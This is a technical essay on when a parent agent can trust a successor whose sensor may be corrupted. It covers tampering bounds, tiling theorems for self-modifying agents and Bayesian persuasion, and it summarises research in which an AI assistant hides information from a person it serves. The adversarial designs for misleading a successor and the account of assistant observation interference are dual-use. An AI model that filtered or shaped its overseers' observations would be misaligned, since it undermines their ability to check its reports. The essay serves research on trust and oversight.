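If the sensor is uncorrupted, the causal graph of the machine example has an arrow from the machine's condition to the sensor reading and another from the reading to the successor's action. The outcome depends on the machine's condition and the action. Apart from the sensor's ordinary errors, only the machine influences the reading. This is a substantial claim, because every arrow missing from a causal graph is an assumption that one thing has no direct effect on another.

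If an adversary can act on the sensor, the graph needs a node for the adversary and an arrow from it to the reading. It also needs an arrow from the machine to the adversary if the adversary can see the machine's condition.

If the successor can act on its own sensor, the graph has to cover at least two moments, since a causal graph cannot contain a loop. An earlier action affects a later reading, which affects a later action. Soares's basic graph cannot represent this because it has only one observation and one action for the successor. His worked example, Botworld, can. Botworld is a grid on which robots run programs. A robot's input depends on events in its square, and those events depend on what nearby robots, including the robot itself, have just done. A parent that knows the rules of Botworld can work out all these arrows from them, whereas in a factory somebody has to find out which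 arrows exist.

Now suppose the parent uses the honest graph, but an adversary turns the light green whenever the machine is faulty. The machine is sound and the light is green in 54% of all cases, as before, but the machine is faulty and the light is green in 40% of cases instead of 4%. After a green light, the machine is sound with probability 0.54 / 0.94, or 0.574, and running it is worth −27.7. Delegation is worth 0.54 × 100 − 0.40 × 200 = −26. The parent still has a valid proof that delegation is worth at least 0, and a second proof checker would also accept it, because every line follows from the premises.

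The same thing happens if the successor fixes the light on green earlier. Its policy of running on green then amounts to always running, which is worth −20, and the parent's proof remains valid.

### A bound for every channel close to the model

The parent could add the adversary to its graph, but it would then need probabilities for everything the adversary might do. A cruder repair is to prove a bound that holds for every channel sufficiently close to the one in the model. Let P be the model's probabilities for each combination of machine condition and reading, and let Q be the true ones. The total variation distance between them is

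$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

where x runs over the combinations. This is the amount of probability that would have to move from some combinations to others to turn P into Q.

Let f(x) be the utility that a fixed policy brings in case x, and suppose it always lies between m and M. The difference between the policy's expected utilities under P and Q is

$$\sum_x (P(x)-Q(x))\,f(x) \;\le\; dM - dm = (M-m)\,d.$$

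The inequality holds because the positive differences between P and Q add up to d and the negative ones add up to −d. Utilities in the machine example run from −200 to 100, so a corrupted channel can lower the parent's expected utility by at most 300d. Delegation is therefore worth at least 46 − 300d, which is more than the value of stopping the machine as long as d is below 0.153.

Suppose a sensor is stuck on green 20% of the time, regardless of the machine's condition. The successor still runs the machine on green and stops it on red.

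| Machine and reading | Probability in the model | Probability with the faulty sensor | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, green | 0.54 | 0.552 | 100 |
| Sound, red | 0.06 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Faulty, green | 0.04 | 0.112 | −200 |
| Faulty, red | 0.36 | 0.288 | 0 |

Being stuck changes the reading only when the light would otherwise have been red, so d is 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084. The bound limits the loss to 25.2, so delegation is still worth at least 20.8. Its actual value is 0.552 × 100 − 0.112 × 200 = 32.8, so the true loss is 13.2.

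The bound is loose here mainly because it allows a loss of 300 per unit of probability. That would require turning sound machines that run well into faulty machines that run and break, which a sensor cannot do. If the parent may assume that corruption affects only the reading, the worst change is a false green on a faulty machine, which loses 200, so the maximum loss falls to 200d, or 16.8. The actual loss is smaller still because some false greens appear on sound machines, where running is the right choice.

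When the adversary turns every faulty machine's light green, d is 0.36. The general bound guarantees only that delegation is worth at least −62. The tighter bound guarantees at least −26, which is exactly what delegation is worth in this case. Neither bound would allow the parent to delegate.

This repair assumes that the channel is within d of the model, rather than exactly as modelled. The new premise is easier to believe, but it is still about the world, and the parent cannot get d from the successor's code. However, d can never exceed the tampering rate t, because the readings differ from the honest ones only when something corrupts them. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the successor uses more evidence. With ten such sensors, each stuck independently 20% of the time, the individual distances add up to 0.84. A bound calculated from that sum would be useless because it would allow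 a loss of 252.

### A tiling theorem for agents that don't update

Results based on probability can avoid the Löbian obstacle, because the agent doesn't have to prove that its successor's proofs are sound. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves enough to have no motive to change those properties.

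Their theorem concerns agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does not update its probabilities on an observation before choosing an action. It asks which response to that observation it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and scores each response by its prior, meaning the probabilities it started with. In the version that the theorem covers, the action it takes on observation o is

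$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a E_p[\,u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\,],$$

where p is the prior and u is utility.

An updateless agent and one that updates in the ordinary way act differently in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent that has updated on heads refuses, because paying can now only lose it money. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss, committing to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. In the machine example, the response to green has no effect on what happens after red, so both kinds of agent act alike if they start with the same probabilities.

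Suppose an agent could rewire itself at the start of a shift so that it will stop the machine on green. The theorem states that no action of this kind is strictly better, by the agent's own prior, than the best action that leaves its program alone. It rests on five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: rewiring changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further rewiring.
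- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire while already having the new response. The environment neither rewards nor punishes the rewiring itself.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects that choosing a response by looking for the best pair of actions will bring at least the value of the best pair.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that its best response to one observation, chosen separately, is also part of the best pair.
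- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows the updateless rule, although it need not know which actions the rule will select.

The proof starts from the value of rewiring. Fairness equates this with the value of a pair of ordinary actions, which cannot exceed the value of the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least that much if its later choice comes from a search for the best pair. Action Coordination replaces that search with the agent's usual rule, and Knowledge of Decision Procedure means the agent already expects to follow that rule. The agent therefore expects no more value from rewiring than from its best action without rewiring.

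Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption, because it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Their theorem also assumes that self-modification is certain to work. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) reports that a later paper instead gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

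Kapelko's *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that if Faith in Joint Argmax holds only up to an error ε, rewiring can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the proof uses the assumption once and doesn't amplify the error. Kapelko then gives conditions under which a learning agent's errors shrink to zero on average. One condition is that the rewards the agent observes match the true values of its choices in the long run. A reward sensor that consistently reads too high after one of those choices would violate this integrity assumption.

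Because the agent scores every action by one prior, it also never has to trust a later estimate. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier proof for agents that do update, had to assume this trust. It describes the assumption as false in general, but plausible where the later self is guaranteed to be certain of a claim exactly when the claim is true. This condition is close to clause (ii) of Qualified Reflection. Demski has since turned to trust between agents that update, according to his mentor profile (*Abram Demski*) at MATS, a research training programme.

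The updateless theorem doesn't explicitly cover tampering, but its setup implies a way to handle it, because Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation. If someone changes a stored entry from red to green, the agent observes "green", and its policy already contains a response to that. The agent uses its prior to evaluate this response across every way the entry could have come about, including tampering, so it accounts for tampering to the extent that its prior represents it.

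An agent whose prior includes the sensor that is stuck on green 20% of the time scores running on green at 32.8 and runs the machine. An agent whose prior includes the adversary who turns every faulty machine's light green scores it at −26 and stops. An agent with the honest prior scores it at 46 and runs the machine, whether or not the adversary exists. The theorem can apply to all three agents, because none of its assumptions requires the prior to be correct, and Demski and colleagues describe their probabilities as the agent's subjective beliefs. If the adversary does exist, the agent with the honest prior would do better to rewire itself to stop on green, but it would expect to lose 46 by doing so.

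## Correcting estimates for a channel that fails at a known rate

A parent that knows how often a channel fails, and what it delivers when it does, can put both facts into the successor's model. Let t be the tampering rate, the probability that the channel is corrupted on a given occasion, whether by a fault or by an attacker. The probability of reading e under hypothesis h is then a mixture:

$$P(e \mid h) = (1-t)\,P_{\text{honest}}(e \mid h) + t\,P_{\text{alt}}(e \mid h).$$

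The first term is the probability that the honest channel would deliver e, weighted by trust, and the second is the same probability for the corrupted channel, weighted by distrust. An informed successor applies Bayes' rule to this mixture, while a naive successor applies it to the first term alone.

### A sensor stuck on green

Suppose the faulty sensor from the earlier example is stuck on green with probability t instead of 0.2. A sound machine then shows green with probability 0.9 + 0.1t, and a faulty one with probability 0.1 + 0.9t. Running on green and stopping on red is worth

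$$0.6(0.9+0.1t)\times 100 - 0.4(0.1+0.9t)\times 200 = 46 - 66t.$$

This is a weighted average of 46, the value with a working sensor, and −20, the value of always running the machine.

| t | Probability of soundness after green | Correct estimate of running after green | Value of delegating to a naive successor | Value of delegating to an informed successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.931 | 79.3 | 46 | 46 |
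| 0.2 | 0.831 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 16.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0.642 | −7.4 | −6.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

In every row, the naive successor reports 79.3 after a green light. Once t exceeds 46/66, or 0.697, the parent would do better to stop the machine without looking at the sensor. An informed successor would also stop it, because it knows that a green light is then too weak as evidence to justify running the machine. A red light still means what it did before for both successors, since a stuck sensor never shows red.

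The naive successor also reports higher values on average as the sensor gets worse, because green appears more often. With t at 0.2, the reported value of the chosen action averages 0.664 × 79.3 = 52.7, while the true value has fallen to 32.8.

When t is below 0.697, the two successors make the same choices, so the naive one's exaggeration does no harm if the only options are running and stopping. It can cause a loss if there is also a technician who charges 15 to find out for certain whether the machine is sound. After a green light, the naive successor values this inspection at 93.1 − 15 = 78.1 and running at 79.3, so it runs the machine without an inspection. When t is 0.2, the inspection is actually worth 83.1 − 15 = 68.1 and running is worth 49.4, so the naive successor gives up 18.7 each time the light is green.

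### Subtracting the expected excess

A parent that already has a naive successor can correct its reports from outside. The formula is Briggs's Distorted Reflection:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r) = r - D_r.$$

The correction $D_r$ is the amount by which the parent expects r to be too high. To calculate it, the parent lists the situations W in which the successor would end with credence r, each consisting of a body of evidence together with the fact that the successor reached r. It then averages the excess over them:

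$$D_r = \frac{\sum_W \big[r - P_0(A \mid W)\big]\,P_0(W)}{P_0(P_1(A)=r)}.$$

Briggs applies this to a magician named Persi. A listener is 90% certain that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and knows that Persi is eloquent enough to convince anyone completely. If Persi reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows the result, a 5% chance that he is guessing and is right, and a 5% chance that he is guessing and is wrong. The listener's later credence in heads will be 1, but the evidence supports only 0.95, so the correction is 0.05. Supposing now that they will become certain of heads, the listener should be 95% confident in heads.

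In a second version, Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but the listener believes him anyway. A quick report of heads has probability 0.05 and warrants a credence of 0.5, while a slow one has probability 0.45 and warrants a credence of 1. The correction is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5, which is again 0.05. Dividing the evidence more finely doesn't change the correction, but a listener who paid attention to Persi's speed would believe the slow reports and treat the quick ones as coin tosses.

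For the sensor that is stuck 20% of the time, the naive successor reaches a credence of 0.931 only after green. The correct credence is 0.831, so the correction is 0.10, or 29.9 in the expected utility of running the machine.

Distorted Reflection follows from the rules of probability alone, so it is safe but limited. To find $D_r$, the parent must already know what credence each reading supports, which requires a model of how the channel fails. A correction of zero doesn't prove that the successor is good. As Briggs points out, expected overestimates and underestimates can cancel, and the parent then obeys Reflection by luck. The correction changes only the parent's beliefs, so the naive successor still declines the inspection. A parent that can change the successor's model should do that instead.

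### Why a rare reading arouses suspicion

The mixture can be derived from more basic principles. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) consider an agent that receives a signal and a description of how likely the signal is under each hypothesis. They show that five axioms about the agent's choices hold exactly when the agent updates by Bayes' rule and takes the description at face value.

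One of these axioms, Homogeneity, requires that the agent's choices stay the same when all the likelihoods of a signal are multiplied by the same number. A green light with likelihoods 0.9 and 0.1 should then have the same effect as one with likelihoods 0.0009 and 0.0001. Noor and Yang identify this axiom with complete trust in the description.

The other four axioms are easier to accept for an agent in doubt:

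- If the agent would prefer one option to another whichever of two processes produced the signal, it also prefers that option when it doesn't know which of them did.
- A choice that depends only on certain hypotheses depends only on how likely the signal is under those hypotheses.
- Making a signal less informative moves the agent's choices back towards those it would have made without it.
- Some possible descriptions of the signal would change what the agent chooses.

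Noor and Yang prove that an agent that keeps these four and drops Homogeneity must update on a fixed-weight mixture of the described likelihoods and some alternative ones. The proof needs at least four hypotheses, although they also apply the formula to two. The agent still applies Bayes' rule, but to a larger model that includes the possibility that the description is false. The other non-Bayesian updating rules they compare all keep Homogeneity, so those rules describe errors of reasoning rather than a lack of trust.

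Noor and Yang illustrate the difference with a text message asking for money. A family member sends such a message with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both ratios are 2, so a completely trusting reader who began at even odds would put the chance of real need at 66.7% in either case. If there is a 1% chance that the sender is a scammer, who always asks, the reader should still be 66% confident that the family member is in need, but only 50.2% confident that the acquaintance is. The estimates differ because the acquaintance's message has a 98.5% chance of being a scam, compared with 2% for the family member's.

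Trust in a channel rises after a reading if the honest channel was more likely than the alternative to produce it, and falls if it was less likely. With a sensor stuck on green 20% of the time, the honest channel shows green with probability 0.58 and the stuck one with probability 1. Trust in the sensor therefore drops from 0.80 to 0.70 after a green light and rises to 1 after a red light. After a green light, the informed successor's credence in soundness is the weighted average of its credence if the channel is honest (0.931) and its credence if the channel is stuck (0.6), which is 0.70 × 0.931 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.83.

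Briggs's treatment of the drug LSQ gives the same result. The drug plants a false memory of a divine announcement, so the correction depends on how probable the drug is compared with a real announcement. If the drug has a probability of 1% and the announcement one in a million, the correction is about 0.989, which leaves almost nothing of the later credence of 0.99.

E. T. Jaynes analyses a case like this from the literature on telepathy in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give about 7,420. If telepathy and chance were the only explanations, the probability of telepathy would be a decimal starting with over a hundred nines. Jaynes adds other explanations under the name "deception", which covers honest mistakes in record keeping as well as fraud. These predict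 the reported score about as well as telepathy does, and Jaynes considers each of them more probable than telepathy before seeing the score. The evidence against chance therefore mostly supports deception, and a higher score would only strengthen that conclusion.

Noor and Yang's result assumes that the amount of trust and the alternative likelihoods stay fixed when the description of the channel changes. This is reasonable for a jammed relay, which affects cheap and expensive sensors in the same way. It is less reasonable if the description itself is a reason for doubt, as when a supplier advertises a sensor that never errs. Noor and Yang acknowledge that trust would then have to depend on what the agent had been told.

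### Why an informed successor is never worse than none

David Blackwell developed a way to compare two sources of information without knowing what decision they will serve. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who sees only the second could produce the first by adding random noise. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved that the original signal is then at least as useful as the garbled one in every decision problem. For problems with two hypotheses, he also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem, the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the equivalence for experiments generally and adds a third condition, that every strategy available with the garbled signal is also available with the original.

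One direction of the theorem follows from the third condition. Anyone with the original signal can add the noise themselves and act on the result, so the garbled signal offers nothing extra.

The stuck sensor is a garbling of the working one, because changing the working sensor's red readings to green with probability t, and leaving its green readings alone, reproduces the stuck sensor's readings. An informed successor with the stuck sensor can therefore never expect more than 46, the value with the working sensor. Having no evidence is also a garbling of the stuck sensor, since the successor can ignore the reading, so the informed successor can never expect less than 0, which the parent gets by stopping the machine. The informed successor's value at each t is the larger of 46 − 66t and 0.

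Random errors in both directions work similarly. A display that swaps red and green one time in ten is equivalent to one that shows the honest reading 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. Noor and Yang show more generally that if k is the chance of changing the first signal into the second and k′ the chance of the reverse, the garbled channel is a mixture with weight 1 − k − k′ on the honest channel and k + k′ on an uninformative one. With the swapping display, delegation is worth 34.8.

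The upper limit of 46 requires the noise to depend only on the honest reading, which may not be the case if an adversary can see the machine. The lower limit holds for any channel that the successor models correctly, but not if the successor has the wrong t. The naive successor can lose up to 20 by underestimating t, and overestimating t can also cause losses. If the sensor always works but the successor assumes that t is above 0.697, the successor never runs the machine and the parent forgoes 46. A smaller overestimate still biases the successor's beliefs. If the sensor always works but the successor assumes that t is 0.2, its credence that a machine is sound will average 0.54, although 60% of the machines are sound.

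### A ceiling on what one reading can show

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a reading. It is the probability of the reading if the machine is sound, divided by its probability if the machine is faulty, and it is the number by which the reading multiplies the odds of soundness. The working sensor has a ratio of 9 for green. If green appears with probability a on sound machines and b on faulty ones when the sensor works, the ratio with a chance t of being stuck is

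$$\frac{(1-t)a + t}{(1-t)b + t} \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}.$$

The numerator can't exceed 1, and the denominator can't fall below t, so a sensor with a 1% chance of being stuck has a ratio of at most 100, even if it otherwise never errs. The same fault weakens the evidence from less accurate sensors proportionally less, lowering the 90% sensor's ratio only from 9 to 8.3.

Whether a ceiling of 100 on the ratio matters depends on the stakes. The odds that the machine is sound start at 1.5 to 1, and a green light from the otherwise perfect sensor raises them to 150 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%. That is ample when a ruined machine costs 200. If it cost 200,000, running the machine would require odds of more than 2,000 to 1, and so a ratio above 1,333. However accurate the sensor was otherwise, it could reach that ratio only if its chance of being stuck fell below 0.075%.

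Forensic scientists faced the same problem with DNA. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken report in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA* that some experts testified in the early days of DNA testing that false positives were impossible. Suppose an unrelated person has one chance in a billion of matching a sample, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every thousand comparisons of samples that don't match. A reported match then multiplies the odds that the sample came from the suspect by only about a thousand, so quoting just the one-in-a-billion figure overstates the evidence about a millionfold.

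The chance of an error in an argument also limits how much confidence the argument can justify. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines calculations that assign a very small probability to a catastrophe, using the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. Such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the theory, model or arithmetic is much larger than the calculated probability, that probability is a poor guide to the risk. The same limit applies to a parent's calculation that its successor is almost certain to be safe.

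### When another green light makes things worse

Repeating a weak reading helps less than it seems to if the readings share a hidden fault. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give an example from cryptography, where programs use the Rabin–Miller test to check that a number is prime. Each round of the test accepts a composite number with probability at most 1/4, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of error to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for code that has been in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, that fault becomes the more likely source of error, so further rounds barely reduce the total chance of error and error-correcting memory helps far more.

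In the primality test, repetition eventually stops helping. With the machine's sensor it can do harm. Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that the sensor is permanently stuck on green, and that a working sensor errs independently each time. The likelihood ratio after n green lights in a row is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9^n + 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.1^n + 0.2}.$$

| Greens in a row | Likelihood ratio, naive successor | Likelihood ratio, informed successor | Probability that the sensor is stuck | Correct estimate of running |
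|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 49.4 |
| 2 | 81 | 4.1 | 0.34 | 57.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 3.9 | 0.36 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 2.4 | 0.54 | 34.7 |

A working sensor is very unlikely to misread a faulty machine twice, so if the machine is faulty and the sensor has shown two greens, the sensor is almost certainly stuck. A third green does little to change that. But a working sensor on a sound machine should show red one time in ten, so each further green makes it less likely that the sensor is working and the machine is sound. After 24 greens in a row, the informed successor stops the machine, while the naive one is practically certain that the machine is sound.

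A single red light among the greens can raise the likelihood ratio sharply, because it proves that the sensor isn't stuck. Two greens and a red have a ratio of 9, more than twice that of three greens. Nine greens and a red have a ratio of 43 million. A successor that discarded the red reading as an outlier would lose its best evidence that the sensor works.

Gunn and colleagues find the same rise and fall in other settings. In one, a laboratory uses a test that errs 30% of the time to determine whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop whose methods make the test positive 90% of the time regardless of origin. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positive results and then falls back towards 50%.

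Gunn and colleagues model a police line-up using error rates from experiments with witnesses, who identify a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, the researchers estimate, an innocent one 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, and the initial probability of guilt is 50%, that probability never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. It falls after the third unanimous identification. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. Their model supports the rule, though they concede that its exact curves are probably wrong, partly because judges talk to one another.

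The decline in confidence also depends on what information a failed channel still provides. If most contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at the British share of those pots instead of 50%. If the test kept some power to distinguish contaminated pots, confidence would fall for a while and then climb towards certainty as the laboratory gathered enough results for the weaker test to be useful. For a channel that fails completely, Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper threshold as well as a lower one when a decision depends on how many results agree. In the machine example, that means running the machine after 23 greens in a row but not after 24.

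None of this happens if the fault comes and goes independently with each reading. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) study a learner who receives each signal from a freshly drawn source without seeing which one. They show that such a signal is equivalent to one from the average source. For the sensor, each green then has a ratio of 3.3 whatever came before, and ten greens have a combined ratio of about 147,000 instead of 2.4. By their formula, knowing which readings were stuck would be worth at most about 3.5 times as much data in large samples with these figures. The tampering rate is 0.2 in both cases, so a parent that has measured only how often the sensor sticks can't tell whether ten greens are overwhelming evidence or weaker evidence than one.

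## When an adversary chooses what the successor sees

A stuck sensor shows green whatever condition the machine is in. An adversary who can see the machine can choose each reading based on its condition, so the damage depends on what the adversary wants. Suppose the adversary picks the reading with probability t, and the sensor works normally the rest of the time. The successor is naive, so it runs the machine when the reading is green and stops it when the reading is red.

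| Aim of the person tampering | Reading they choose | Value of delegating | Rate above which stopping is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the parent | Green if sound, red if faulty | 46 + 14t | None |
| Keep the machine idle | Always red | 46 − 46t | None |
| Get the machine run | Always green | 46 − 66t | 69.7% |
| Get faulty machines run | Green if faulty, the normal reading if sound | 46 − 72t | 63.9% |
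| Cost the parent as much as possible | Green if faulty, red if sound | 46 − 126t | 36.5% |

The last row is complete inversion, in which every sound machine stops and every faulty one runs. Inversion is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80, so delegation at tampering rate t is worth (1 − t) × 46 − 80t, or 46 − 126t. At a tampering rate of 50%, delegation is worth anywhere from −17 to 53 depending on the adversary's aim, so a parent that has measured only the rate can't tell whether to delegate.

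The table assumes that the person tampering gains control equally often with sound and faulty machines. An adversary that can choose when to tamper needs to do so far less often to cancel the whole 46. If it tampers only when a faulty machine would have shown red, each false green loses 200, so tampering on 23% of all occasions is enough.

If the adversary always inverts the reading, which does a naive successor the most harm, an informed successor treats red as proof that the machine is sound, and delegation is worth 60, more than with the honest sensor. If the adversary inverts the reading between 36.5% and 52.4% of the time, neither colour is strong enough evidence to justify running the machine, so the informed successor stops it and delegation is worth 0.

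### Persuading a successor that knows the policy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much a sender can influence a receiver who updates correctly and knows that the sender designed the evidence for its own benefit. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation uncovered everything, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor, who wants a conviction every time, instead designs an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, which is 60% of all defendants.

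An adversary that wants the machine run can treat the successor in the same way. The successor runs the machine if its credence in soundness is at least two thirds. Suppose every sound machine shows green, and a faulty one shows green with probability q. After green, the credence is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4q},$$

which equals two thirds when q is 0.75. Green then appears with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the successor runs the machine 90% of the time, compared with 58% for the honest sensor. Delegation is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 0. The successor has made no mistake, but it gains exactly nothing over stopping the machine without looking.

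No adversary can get an informed successor to run the machine with probability above 0.9. By the successor's own probabilities, its later credences must average 0.6. It runs the machine only when its credence is at least two thirds, so the probability that it runs the machine is at most 0.6 divided by two thirds, which is 0.9. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this requirement on the average is the only limit Bayes' rule places on the adversary.

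The gain disappears because the adversary adds false greens until the successor is indifferent between running and stopping. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver breaks a tie in the sender's favour. An adversary unwilling to rely on this could lower q to 0.74, which would leave the parent a gain of 0.8. Against a naive successor, the adversary has no reason to limit the false greens, so it can show green every time, and the parent loses 20.

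All this requires the adversary to stick to its policy. Once it sees that the machine is faulty, it would rather always show green than show it three times in four. If the successor expects it to do so, green carries no information and the machine never runs. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can commit to a policy, but they also show that a sender who can't commit never does better, so 90% is an upper limit in either case.

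*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies partial commitment, in which a sender announces how an institution will report and the institution follows that policy with a known probability. Otherwise, the sender chooses the message after seeing the truth. Applied to the machine, the model implies that an adversary that can overwrite up to 75% of the readings can still get the machine run 90% of the time, by announcing a more honest policy for the other readings. If it can overwrite more than 75%, more than three quarters of faulty machines will show green, so an informed successor never runs the machine.

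More tampering can even benefit the receiver. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. When the bank is fully independent, the leader asks for a vague report, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as without a report. When the leader can overrule the bank a third of the time, a vague report would no longer persuade the firm to invest heavily, so the leader commissions a fully revealing one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. This result requires the firm to know that the leader can overrule the bank.

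### True readings that someone has selected

An adversary can also mislead a successor without falsifying anything, by choosing which true readings to pass on. The Monty Hall puzzle is the standard example of the error of ignoring how evidence was selected. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open another door with a goat behind it, and he opens door 3. If the contestant updates only on the car not being behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely. But the host was certain to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he makes that choice by tossing a coin, the car is behind door 1 with probability 1/3 and door 2 with probability 2/3.

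*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, examines when an agent may update on the content of a message and ignore how someone came to send it. The agent may do so under a condition called coarsening at random, which requires a message to be equally probable in every state that it leaves open. In the puzzle, "not door 3" leaves doors 1 and 2 open. The host must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the condition requires him always to open it if the car is behind door 1. He would then open door 2 only if the car was behind door 3, so the condition can't also hold for "not door 2", whatever the host's policy.

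The condition always holds if no two of the possible messages can be true together. It also holds if somebody picks a sensor without regard to the state of the world and passes on whatever that sensor shows. But an agent can't confirm the condition from the messages alone. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof that any frequencies of messages are compatible with it, although they show that the agent may have to rule out states it had considered possible.

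Selection can do nearly as much for an adversary as designing the whole channel. Suppose it takes 13 readings from the honest sensor, which errs independently each time, and may forward only one. It forwards a green if it has one. A sound machine is practically certain to yield a green, and a faulty one yields at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{13} = 0.746.$$

This is just below the 75% the persuading adversary would choose. A naive successor that sees green values running the machine at 79.3, though running it is worth about 0.4. An informed successor, which knows about the 13 readings, also runs the machine, 89.8% of the time, and gains almost nothing. If the adversary took a fourteenth reading, the successor would do better to stop.

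The successor may not know how many readings the adversary took, so it can't be sure that it has seen them all. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart, 2025) models a sender who runs experiments in private and then decides which verifiable results to disclose to a receiver, who doesn't know how many experiments the sender was able to run. Under general conditions, the sender does as well as one that could commit in advance. Checking that every forwarded reading is authentic would therefore not protect the successor from an adversary that withholds others.

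### What knowing the policy achieves

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) considers a person and an AI assistant who share the same goals but each see only part of the situation. The assistant can interfere with what the person observes. The paper proves that a person who knows the assistant's policy and how the rest of the environment works can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that, for example, 70% of the claims they hold with 70% credence are true.

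The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment. The person expands each possible state of the world to include what the assistant has seen and what it last did. The person can then use the assistant's known policy to calculate the probability of each next step, and update in the ordinary way. The argument doesn't depend on the assistant's motives, so it also covers an adversary. It still works if the policy changes over time, as long as the person knows the starting policy and the rule for changing it.

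Interference leaves the observer less certain. The persuading adversary knows the machine's condition, and if it revealed that condition, the successor's credence that the machine is sound would be 1 or 0. Instead, the successor's credence after seeing green is two thirds. This is calibrated, since two thirds of the machines that show green are sound, but it is worth nothing to the parent.

Emmons and colleagues also show that interference can be benign. In one example, a user asks for the available versions of a software package. The assistant can see which ones are incompatible with the rest of the system, but it can communicate only by hiding entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Taken alone, this action removes information, but a user who knows the policy can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. A user who takes the list at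 face value also chooses well. A parent that discovers someone filtering its successor's readings therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the filtering does harm.

According to Emmons and colleagues, an observer who doesn't know the policy can still form beliefs using a prior over possible policies, but those beliefs are calibrated only if the prior is. A parent can estimate such a prior for a loose wire from maintenance records. Estimating one is much harder for an adversary that nobody has yet observed and that may choose a policy because the parent considers that policy unlikely.

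### A prior over adversaries or the worst case

Suppose the parent knows that tampering occurs half the time, but not whether it will be complete inversion or a constant green. Delegation is worth −17 under inversion and 13 under constant green. If the parent assigns inversion a probability of w, delegation has an expected value of 13 − 30w, so the parent should delegate when w is below about 43%. A parent that judges each option by its worst case stops the machine regardless of w.

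The argument for using a prior is that the parent usually knows something about who might tamper and why. A rival that profits when the machine runs has no reason to turn a sound machine's light red, so planning for complete inversion would give up 13 to guard against an adversary that doesn't exist. The argument for planning for the worst case is that it gives a guarantee without making the parent invent a probability. But *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves, for decisions in general, that planning for the worst case can never yield more than the best choice would without an adversary, and that allowing for a stronger adversary can only lower the guaranteed value.

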